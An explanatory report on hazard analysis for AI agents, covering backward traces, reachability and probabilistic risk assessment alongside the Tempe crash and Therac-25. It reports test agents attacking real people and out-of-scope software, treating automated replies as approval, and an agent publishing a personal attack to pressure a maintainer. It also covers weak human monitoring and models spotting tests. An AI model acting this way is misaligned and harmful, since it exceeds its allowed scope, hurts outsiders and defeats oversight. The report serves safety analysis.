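Opacity means that people cannot see how a system arrives at its output. Most people could not explain how the chip in a pocket calculator works, but they can predict what it will show for 2 + 2. By contrast, anyone can read the code of an open-source chess program, but hardly anyone can predict its 30th move, beyond knowing that it will be legal.

An agent can also do something dangerous without a hostile aim. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the July exercise, and its *Incident Report*, published in August, concludes that the agent acted as it did to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A computer virus that wipes disks every Friday, by contrast, is hostile but entirely predictable.

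### Three ways to put the agent into a trace

An analyst can assume that the agent obeys its rule, that it stays within a wider but still bounded set of actions, or that it may do anything it physically can. The earlier trace of the switching example is based on the first assumption, and the trace below is based on the last. The agent can now energise a dead line regardless of the record, while the crew still follows its own rule. As before, each state lists the line, the crew and the record.

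| Round | States added | Event that leads toward the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (live, on, off) and (live, on, on) | these are the hazard |
| 1 | (dead, on, off) and (dead, on, on) | energise |
| 2 | (dead, off, off) and (dead, off, on) | crew enters |
| 3 | (live, off, off), the initial state, and (live, off, on) | isolate |

The search again collects all eight states, and the shortest chain from the initial state still has three events. More importantly, the state (dead, on, on), where the crew is on a dead line and has reported it, is now one event from the hazard. With an obedient agent it was four events away, so a correct record no longer protects the crew as it did before.

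Whether the agent obeys its rule affects which repairs are worth making. Suppose the company installs a gate that updates the record the instant the crew goes onto the line or comes off it. If the agent obeys its rule, the hazard becomes unreachable, because the agent energises the line only when the record reads "off", which now always means that nobody is there. If the agent is free to ignore the record, the chain "isolate, crew enters, energise" is still possible, so the gate doesn't prevent the hazard.

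A bounded set lies between these extremes. For example, the agent might follow its rule but read a copy of the record that can be one event out of date. It can then energise the line if the record is "off" now or was "off" just before the latest event. To trace this, the analyst has to add the previous reading to the state. The table shows whether the agent's next command could put the crew on a live line.

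| Assumption about the agent | Crew on dead line, not yet reported | Crew has just reported | Crew has reported twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| obeys its rule | yes | no | no |
| may use the previous reading | yes | yes | no |
| may send any command at any time | yes | yes | yes |

If the out-of-date copy is the only problem, a second report solves it, because the previous reading is then also "on". But if the agent may send any command, no number of reports is enough.

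The analyst can mix these treatments. For the company's list, the analyst could reasonably rely on the switch accepting only two commands, but allow for the agent ignoring the record whenever a message contradicts it.

Even the most cautious treatment relies on the analyst's assumptions about what the agent is physically able to do. For a program, that depends mostly on its connections and permissions. If the switching agent can log in to the records system, it can change "on" to "off". If it can send messages, it can tell the crew that a live line is dead. The search will miss these events unless the analyst adds them to the model. AISI made a mistake of this kind in July. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it to act against real people. In a later post about the incident, AISI (2026) states that test environments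 have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### When one party can force the hazard

An ordinary backward search includes (dead, off, off), although the crew could avoid all danger from that state by staying off the line. A stricter definition includes only states from which one party can force the hazard whatever the other party does.

Engineers use this definition for aircraft and robots, in a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability after the type of equation they solve. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, define several versions. In simplified notation, the one most useful for safety is:

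A = { s : ∃ b, ∀ a, the system starting in s enters T before the time limit }

Here T is the set of hazardous states, a is what the first party does to stay out of T, and b is a strategy for the second party. ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". So a state belongs to A if the second party has some strategy that brings the system into T whatever the first party does. An ordinary backward search uses ∃ for both parties, as if they were cooperating to cause the accident.

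The order of the signs in the formula matters. The second party's strategy comes first, but it is a rule for responding to the first party rather than a fixed list of moves. The second party can therefore take account of what the first party is doing at that instant, but not of what it will do later. Bansal and colleagues give the second party this slight advantage so that any guarantee holds in the worst case. The second party can also be the wind, which doesn't react to a pilot, but one of the possible gusts will be the worst for whatever the pilot does.

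Their example is a pair of aircraft. American rules require them to stay at least five miles apart horizontally, so T contains every state in which they are closer than that. The first party is one aircraft and the second is the other. If they are six miles apart and flying straight at each other, they are almost certainly in A, because no turn would be quick enough. They are probably not in A if they are flying away from each other at that distance, since the first aircraft can keep going while the other turns round.

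To compute A, engineers give each state a value V. For the aircraft, V could be the smallest distance that will ever separate them, minus five miles, if the first does its best to stay away and the second does its best to get close. A then consists of the states where V is zero or less. A computer works backward in time from T to calculate V on a grid of states, so state explosion limits this method too. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) extended the method to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, and tested it on a four-legged robot.

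The switching example has no continuous motion, so an analyst can find its set A by hand. Let the crew be the first party and the agent the second, and suppose the agent can always act before the crew does. If the agent can send any command, A contains four states: the two hazardous ones and the two in which the crew is on a dead line. In the other four, the crew is off the line and can stay there, so it can guarantee its safety only by never doing repairs. If the agent obeys its rule, A contains only three states, because the agent cannot energise the line from (dead, on, on).

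### Limiting the other party to plausible actions

Road traffic presents the same difficulty. A driver could swerve into a car in the next lane at any moment, and nothing the other driver does would be certain to prevent a collision. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018) computes the two-party set for a full-size automated car that had to swap lanes with a car driven by a person. For safety, the person steered either a virtual car or a one-tenth-scale model. The computation treated the person as an opponent who was trying to crash, and took about 16 hours on a fairly coarse grid of about ten million points.

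In this case V measures the gap between the cars in metres. It was about 0.5 at the start, with the cars side by side at 8 metres per second, and could fall to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. At −0.3, the cars would overlap by 30 centimetres if the person did everything possible to hit the automated car and the automated car did everything possible to escape. The controller intervened only when V was close to zero, which was too late. A threshold above 0.5 might have left enough time, but the automated car would then have veered out of its lane at the start, even beside a considerate driver.

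Leung and colleagues found that their set was too pessimistic about the person, because the model let the person's car change direction instantly. It was also too optimistic about the automated car, which needs about a second to turn its wheels from one side to the other. Assuming the worst about the person did not make up for this second mistake. They concluded that absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic.

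The two-party set is still less cautious than some alternatives. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, a longer version of the work, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) compare it with a forward method in which the automated car avoids every place the other car could reach. This forbidden area grows with time because the method ignores the automated car's ability to react later.

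Engineers can shrink the set further by assuming the other driver will take only plausible actions. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested this on recordings of 15 two-car encounters at a roundabout, treating one car in each pair as automated. All 15 encounters had ended safely, so every alarm was unnecessary.

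| What the other driver may do | Encounters flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| anything the car is capable of | 15 |
| follow a predicted path within a predicted range of acceleration | 9 |
| the same, adjusted for the driver's apparent willingness to give way | 4 |

To make the last adjustment, a program measures how the other car accelerates and estimates whether its driver intends to go first or yield. It then plans for enough of the driver's possible accelerations to cover 90% of the estimated probability. In one encounter, the other driver was yielding and stopped six metres away, and only the adjusted set allowed the automated car to continue.

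Every reduction in alarms depends on a new assumption. Tian and colleagues assume that the other driver keeps to the predicted path and reacts only by changing speed, so their smallest set does not protect against a driver who swerves. They also deliberately exclude from it the least likely tenth of the driver's behaviour, using the same model of drivers to estimate what is unlikely.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the smaller set is still as good at verifying safety, but their test cannot show this because it contained no dangerous encounters for the set to miss. Even in the four encounters that the set flagged, the cars were on average never less than 2.4 seconds from colliding, and Tian and colleagues give two seconds as the usual threshold for danger.

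Like a driver in the next lane, an AI agent with internet access and a company's passwords could do serious damage at almost any moment. A worst-case trace therefore marks almost every state as dangerous and gives designers little help in choosing between them. Designers can limit the trace to actions the agent might plausibly take, but they have less to base those limits on than traffic engineers, who can draw on extensive records of human driving. Unlike human drivers, an agent can also change overnight, because its supplier can replace the model.

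### What supports an assumption about an agent

Written instructions are the easiest evidence to provide that an agent will do as it should. AISI tested how reliable this evidence is by running OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, before its release, through a simulated version of the July exercise with the filters against cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% and zero for two earlier OpenAI models. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

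The agent had often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An analyst who assumed that "the agent asks before it acts" would often have been right, but the attack would still have gone ahead. The useful assumption is that the agent waits for a person to agree.

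Another source of support is that developers train models to respect limits. AISI relied on this training in July. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained this way. In October, Anthropic wrote that this training "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own", according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. Among other things, Anthropic's models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Several of these cases occurred in regular use rather than tests.

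Researchers can inspect a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, asking it questions, or trying to interpret its internal numbers. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* lists limits that Anthropic acknowledges: the written reasoning is incomplete, the wording of a question changes the answer, and a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences can produce made-up content. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning more than interpretations of the internals, and comparisons between conditions more than any single figure.

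An agent's answers about its own behaviour are particularly weak evidence of how it will act. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated copies of the July exercise. It frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its written reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the targets were part of the simulation. An analyst who interviewed the switching agent about its rule could get a perfect answer and learn little about what it would do at the switch.

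Tests are better evidence because they show what the agent does, but only in the situations they include. The fall from 83% to 13% in Anthropic's replays supports the assumption that a warning about harming real people will hold the agent back if it is given before the attack begins. Once the attack was under way, Infobae reports, the model abandoned it in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the people were real. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI added such information to a summary of the agent's actions so far and found no fall in the rate of attacks. The timing of the warning may explain why the two organisations got such different results. In a backward trace, how the agent responds to a warning before an attack and how it responds during one are therefore separate assumptions.

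### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

AISI's July exercise is the best-documented case of test agents acting against people outside a test. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, with seven models and two versions of the network. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real harm. Most were part of the attempt on the software project.

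The total of 10 in 122, or about 8%, conceals large differences between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| five other models | 44 | 0 |

The overall figure of 8% partly reflects how often AISI chose to run each model. It might have been nearer 20% if AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, and it would have been about 1% without Mythos 5.

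There are other reasons why it is not a deployment rate. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The models are not sold in that configuration. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs without the mistake. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Calculating a rate for ordinary use would require a sample of ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

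The result is more useful to an analyst deciding which events to allow in a trace. A single run is enough to refute the assumption that an agent with these tools and permissions will never try to deceive outsiders. The 44 clean runs do not show that the other five models would never try, because they might have behaved differently on a harder task or in a longer run.

Test behaviour may also fail to carry over because a model can pick up signs that it is in a test. It might then be more careful than in ordinary use because it treats the test as an inspection, or less careful because it treats everyone it deals with as simulated. AISI considers this the main limitation of its simulations with GPT-6 Astra. Newer models than Mythos 5 did better in similar tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree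 on whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it. An improvement due to training should largely carry over to ordinary use, but one due to awareness may disappear there.

Tests are also usually shorter than use. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, before letting its staff use it more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network were hard to test in so short a time.

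AISI found no clear sign of behaviour like July's outside tests, but a milder case occurred in ordinary use. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used graphing program. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into reversing the decision.

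## When the human operator depends on the agent

In the traces of the switching example so far, the crew always knew whether the line was live. But nobody can see an electric current, so if an agent operates the switch, the crew depends mainly on the agent to tell it whether the line is live. The agent knows about the crew only what the crew reports. An analyst who examines only one of them has to assume that the other supplies correct information.

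### What separate analyses miss

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, Harrington (2025) points out that fault trees and similar methods usually model only the equipment, while methods such as task analysis mostly model what people do. One of Harrington's examples is a patient's death at a Tennessee hospital in 2017. A nurse meant to give the claustrophobic patient the sedative Versed before a scan, but instead gave vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Engineers had analysed the hospital's computerised medicine cabinet for hazards, and the nurse had years of training, but nobody had looked as closely at the conditions in which the nurse used the cabinet. The unit was badly short of staff, and the nurse moved between departments and had less experience in radiology than a specialist.

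*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) likewise finds that older methods work well for broken hardware but help analysts less with software and with coordination between people and automation. Methods for estimating human error have a similar gap, since they still deal with a single operator and a single error probability, according to *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026).

Separate analyses are most misleading when each party relies on the other as the safeguard. Suppose the switching agent's supplier leaves out a sensor that would confirm the switch has opened, because crews test a line before they touch it. The electricity company then stops insisting on the test, because the agent has always been right. Each decision is reasonable as long as the other safeguard exists, but together they remove both. Someone who reviews only the agent or only the crew's procedures will find the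 other party's safeguard listed as an assumption, and may not notice that it is gone.

### The crew's belief about the line

To trace such a chain, the analyst adds the crew's belief about the line to the state, which doubles the number of states to 16. The crew's rule changes so that it enters only if it believes the line is dead, even if the line is actually live. In a new event, "announce", the agent sends a message that the line is isolated or live, and the crew believes the message.

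The agent announces "isolated" as soon as it has sent the command to the switch. But the switch takes a few seconds to open and may jam, so in the model the announcement can come before the line is dead. The agent still energises the line only if the record reads "off". Each state below lists the line, the crew, the record and the crew's belief.

| Round | States added | Event that leads toward the hazard |
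|---|---|---|
| 0 | (live, on, any record, any belief) | these are the hazard |
| 1 | (live, off, any record, "dead") | crew enters |
| 1 | (dead, on, off, any belief) | energise |
| 2 | (live, off, any record, "live"), including the initial state | announce "isolated" |
| 2 | (dead, off, off, "dead") | crew enters or energise |

The search now reaches the initial state in two rounds instead of three. In the shortest chain, the agent announces "isolated" and the crew enters the live line.

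In the fault tree for this example, a crew that stepped onto a live line was breaking its rule, but here the crew follows its rule. An analyst who studied only the crew might still record a human error and recommend more training, while one who studied only the agent's commands would find that it sent the correct one and never energised an occupied line.

If the agent announces nothing until the switch has opened, this chain disappears, but a longer one remains. The agent isolates the line, truthfully announces it, and then restores the current before the crew has gone in. The agent's rule allows this because the record of the crew reads "off". The crew then enters, relying on a message about the line that is now out of date, whereas in the first trace the agent relied on an out-of-date record of the crew.

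### Monitoring, approving and taking over

Companies often respond to such risks by assigning a person to catch the agent's mistakes. That person may monitor the agent while it works, approve its actions in advance, or take over when it cannot continue, and each role places different demands on them.

| Role | What the operator must notice | What the operator must know | What the operator must do | Time available |
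|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | a mistake, without any prompt | what the agent should be doing at that moment | stop or correct the agent | from the first visible sign to the hazard |
| Approving | an error in a proposal that may look right | facts that do not come from the agent | refuse, or ask for a change | as long as the agent waits |
| Taking over | an alert, or the agent's silence | the state of the process and how to control it by hand | do the agent's job | from the alert to the hazard |

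Suppose the electricity company puts a supervisor in its control room to monitor the agent's commands. The supervisor has to spot an "energise" command for a line where people are working. If the crew has not reported, the record will not show where they are, so the supervisor needs another way to find out.

As an approver, the supervisor receives a request to restore the current, and the agent waits for an answer. The time available to check each request now depends mostly on workload. With 240 requests in an eight-hour shift, the supervisor has an average of two minutes for each. If it takes three minutes to reach a crew by radio, the supervisor can't check every request and has to approve some on trust.

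If the agent stops working in the middle of a storm, the supervisor who takes over has to know immediately which lines it has isolated, which commands are still on their way and where every crew is. A supervisor who has not switched a line by hand for a year may also be slow at it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, add that operators who step in only when an AI system cannot handle a situation carry a heavier mental load, and may then take the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. An operator in this position is called a "liability sink".

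For monitoring and taking over, an analyst can check whether the role is feasible at all:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the hazard

Suppose the agent displays each "energise" command 30 seconds before the switch closes. The supervisor notices it after 10 seconds, takes 15 seconds to ask the crew by radio whether anyone is on the line, and needs 3 seconds to cancel the command. This takes 28 seconds in total, so the supervisor cancels the command 2 seconds before the switch closes. If the supervisor is watching several lines and notices the command after 20 seconds, the total is 38 seconds and the switch closes before the supervisor can cancel.

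The analyst should use times measured under poor conditions, because an average hides the cases in which the supervisor acts too late. The time to act also includes the equipment's response, such as a car's braking time. A faster agent can fail the test even if it makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, because it leaves the supervisor less time to catch the mistakes it does make. A supervisor with plenty of time may still be looking elsewhere, so passing the test does not make that person a reliable safeguard.

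### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The table is based on the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

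| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | looking down |
| 1.5 | classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | looking down |
| 1.2 | classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking | looking down, then up at about 1 second |
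| 0.2 | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | disengages as the operator takes the wheel | starts to steer left |

The loss is the pedestrian's death, and the hazard is a car heading toward a person with too little room to stop. Working backward, an analyst would first ask why the car did not brake hard in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber's engineers had programmed the system to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took control, because they worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system gave the operator no alert during that second. Afterwards, it could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limit the engineers had set. It was designed to respond to that situation by sounding an alert and slowing down gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften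 the impact.

The car, a Volvo XC90, had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

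Uber's system recognised the emergency more than four seconds after it detected the pedestrian, partly because it discarded the record of where she had been every time it changed her classification. Without that record, it treated her as stationary or, when it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, as traffic that would continue along the next lane. The system also could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after classifying that person as a pedestrian for long enough to track the movement, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

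Uber knew that people crossed there. Its operators encountered them regularly, and their training included a closed course with motorised dummies that behaved like jaywalking pedestrians. In effect, the company trained people to handle a danger that its software handled poorly. Much of the system's safety therefore depended on the assumption that the operator was watching the road.

That assumption was false. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB connects this to automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

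The time test has different results for her two roles. As a monitor, she could have seen the pedestrian clearly when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, and the NTSB calculates that an attentive driver had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. The 1.9-second limit is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground than one at full speed. At 44 mph, with the braking force the NTSB gives, the car would stop in about 70 of the 243 feet available, which leaves about 2.7 seconds to react. An attentive monitor could therefore have prevented the crash, but an operator who waited for the alert could not have, because it came 0.2 seconds before impact.

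An analyst can trace the operator's inattention back to the company. Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. This removed someone who might have seen the pedestrian or noticed the phone. Cameras recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. They had still identified 18 operators who broke the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so the company had evidence that its main safeguard was unreliable.

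The NTSB gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. In a backward trace, her inattention and several decisions that other people made months earlier are all necessary steps. Ryan and colleagues, who use Tempe as an example, propose writing down who is responsible for each decision, action and possible omission, then looking for responsibilities that nobody has, that several parties share, or that nobody has communicated. Responsibility for braking during the one-second delay may be an example of the last kind. Operators knew in general that they had to intervene in emergencies, but they got no signal that the car had recognised one and was leaving the braking to them.

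### Approval that becomes routine

An approver does not have to keep watch in the same way, because the agent stops and asks. But frequent requests can turn approval into a habit. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. It often interrupted treatment with an unexplained error code, and the operator could resume by pressing one key. Most interruptions were harmless, so operators got used to pressing it. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the machine showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the key, and the machine gave the patient a second overdose.

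Modern agents pose a different problem, because their mistakes often produce no error code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch such mistakes. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participants could read it, run it, question the agent and make changes before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that an automatic check caught in another two, and had a fault that the check missed in the last two. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

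Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company will therefore learn little by asking its reviewers whether they are sure. Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

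A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, an approver is a better safeguard just after catching a mistake than after a run of good work.

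Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is presumably the time needed to repair a fault after finding it, so the difference does not show that a minimum review time would help.

People at work may do better than these participants because they usually know their own company's code and have more to lose from a mistake. But they may also do worse, because a third of the tasks here had a hidden fault, and someone who reviews a good agent will see far fewer, which makes complacency more likely. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most discussion of oversight relies either on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or on conceptual argument, so there is little evidence to settle the question.

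*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output and need to supervise it while it works. A review afterwards is also too late for actions that nobody can undo. But supervision during the work turns the approver into a monitor, with the problems that appeared in Tempe. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) states that people must be able to find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively. Putting a person in the loop does not by itself meet this requirement.

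### Methods for joint action

Some newer methods begin with the exchanges between people and machines. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe the person and the machine as two loops, each of which observes, orients itself, decides and acts, possibly at very different speeds. ("Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier stage of a project.) Their analysis has five steps:

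1. Draw the activities and decisions of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark every point where an action by one leads to an action by the other.
3. Apply a general list of failure types to each of these points.
4. Rewrite the failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Analysts ask how often the machine's output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same output. They also ask whether a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, how the machine handles uncertainty, and how it behaves at the edge of the conditions it was made for. Finally, they ask whether the operator will use the output as the designers intended, use it for something else, or ignore it.

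Larwood and colleagues analyze an invented airport where an AI system recommends how to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. In one failure, the air traffic controller can't understand the recommendation in time. Tracing backward, they find two possible causes: unusual data, and a recommendation that keeps changing with small changes in the input. Tracing forward, they find that the controller might start to ignore the system or accept its recommendations without understanding them. Engineers who tested only whether the recommendations were correct would miss both reactions.

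In the switching example, an analyst would mark the point where the agent announces "isolated" and the crew receives the message. The question about acceptable output could lead the analyst to consider a message that is false because the line is still live. But no question on the list covers messages sent too early, and Larwood and colleagues mention time-dependency only as a topic for further development. They also offer no fixed procedure for tracing, so the analyst has to judge when to stop, as with FRAM.

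*Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) adapts STPA to cars in which the driver and the automation share control. Car makers have traditionally relied on the driver to keep control when something goes wrong, and Monkhouse argues that they need to reconsider this as automation takes over more of the driving. The method lists the abilities that driving requires and records who is responsible for each. Such a list could have shown Uber's engineers how heavily they relied on the operator to respond to people crossing away from a crosswalk. For an automated lane-keeping system, Monkhouse also analyses the transfer of control between car and driver. Monkhouse tried the method on several levels of automation, including a highly automated vehicle with engineers from Oxbotica, and calls it a proof of concept that needs further evaluation in product development.

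Harrington, too, builds on STPA, with templates that help engineers without human factors training find reasons why a person might act unsafely. Harrington cites research that contradicts a common belief among such engineers, that they can spot these reasons simply because they are human. The templates also cover managers and organisations.

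## Putting probabilities on chains

The traces so far show which chains can lead to a hazard, but not how often to expect each one. A company that cannot fix everything at once will want estimates of this to decide what to fix first. The usual way to make them is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), PRA became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to study sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core.

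### Multiplying along a chain and adding over chains

The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its events, each given the events before it:

P(chain) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × P(e₃ | e₁, e₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the crew in the switching example reports late in 1 job in 10, and in 1 in 50 of those jobs the agent restores the current before the report arrives. The chain then occurs in 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of jobs, or 1 in 500.

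The second figure has to come from jobs with late reports. Crews may report late mostly during storms, when the agent is also under pressure to restore the current quickly. Over all jobs, the agent might act that early only 1 time in 200. An analyst who used this overall rate would get 0.0005, a quarter of the right answer.

If two chains exclude each other, the analyst adds their probabilities. Suppose the crew also climbs a live line in 1 job in 10,000. The total is 0.002 + 0.0001 = 0.0021 if the analyst counts each job only under the chain that reached the hazard first. Otherwise, jobs in which both chains occurred would count twice.

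### Error rates for people

To use these formulas, an analyst needs to estimate how often people make mistakes. The first widely used method for doing this was THERP, the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain developed at Sandia Laboratories for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The analyst divides a task into small steps and lists the possible errors at each one, such as skipping it, choosing the wrong switch or acting too late. The probability of each error comes from a database compiled from plant records and expert judgement. The analyst adjusts it for working conditions, allows for the chance that somebody notices the error in time, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch of an event tree.

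In one worked example, staff must fit emergency ventilation to processing tanks after an earthquake. A worker connects the equipment wrongly with probability 0.003, and a second worker fails to correct the mistake with probability 0.5, so the mistake remains with probability 0.0015 before any further checks. If the analyst had assumed that the second worker was as reliable as the first and erred independently, the probability would have been 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000009, about 170 times lower. The higher figure is more believable because two people working side by side from the same instructions can easily share a misunderstanding.

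Different analysts using THERP have reached very different results, even for the tasks it was designed for. Its figures are an even poorer guide to how well people supervise AI agents, because they describe steps such as reading an indicator or connecting a hose, whereas a supervisor has to notice someone else's mistake. The analyst needs the probability that the supervisor will miss an error the agent has made, and a good agent's remaining errors may be the ones that look right. In the programming experiment described earlier, people's success also seemed to depend on whether they had just seen a failure. An updated agent may also make different mistakes, so figures for its supervisor can go out of date even if the supervisor has not changed.

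The electricity company could collect new data by planting errors in the agent's requests and counting how many its supervisors catch. The planted errors would have to be about as rare as real ones; otherwise, the supervisors would be unusually alert. With one planted error per 1,000 requests and 240 requests a shift, collecting 100 cases would take more than 400 shifts.

### An agent that sometimes ignores a correct record

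Now suppose the crew has reported, so the record correctly reads "on". The agent breaks its rule once in 1,000 decisions, and it makes 20 decisions about the line while the crew is there. (These figures are invented.) For the hazard to arise first at the third decision, for example, the agent has to obey twice and then break its rule, which has probability 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.001. There are 20 such chains, one for each decision. They exclude each other, so the analyst adds them, and the sum simplifies to:

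P(hazard) = 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.0198

The hazard therefore arises in about 1.98% of jobs. A crew that does 200 jobs a year would be on a live line about four times a year, although the agent makes the right decision 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. Suppose instead that all the violations come from 1 job in 1,000, in which a confusing message makes the agent break its rule at every decision. The average rate per decision is the same, but the hazard now arises in only 0.1% of jobs. However the violations are distributed, the hazard cannot arise in more than 20 × 0.001 = 2% of jobs, so assuming independence gives nearly the worst case here.

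When there are two safeguards, assuming they fail independently can dangerously understate the risk. Suppose the company adds a physical lock to the switch, and the lock fails to protect the crew in 1 job in 10,000. If the lock's failures are unrelated to the agent's, the hazard arises in 0.0198 × 0.0001 of jobs, or about 2 in a million.

But suppose half of the lock's failures happen because the job sheet gives the wrong line number. The crew is working on line 21, the sheet names line 12, and somebody locks the switch for line 12. The agent has the same sheet, so it concludes that the record's correct "on" for line 21 must be out of date, and restores the current to line 21. This happens in 1 job in 20,000, or 50 in a million. The lock's other failures add about 1 in a million, for a total of 51 in a million, roughly 25 times the first estimate.

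The lock still fails in 1 job in 10,000, and the agent's violation rate has barely changed. The total could be anywhere from zero, if no lock failure coincides with a violation, to 100 in a million, if every one does. The two failure rates alone don't narrow that range, so the analyst also has to know what could cause both failures. One way to find out is to trace backward from each failure and see whether the branches lead to a common cause.

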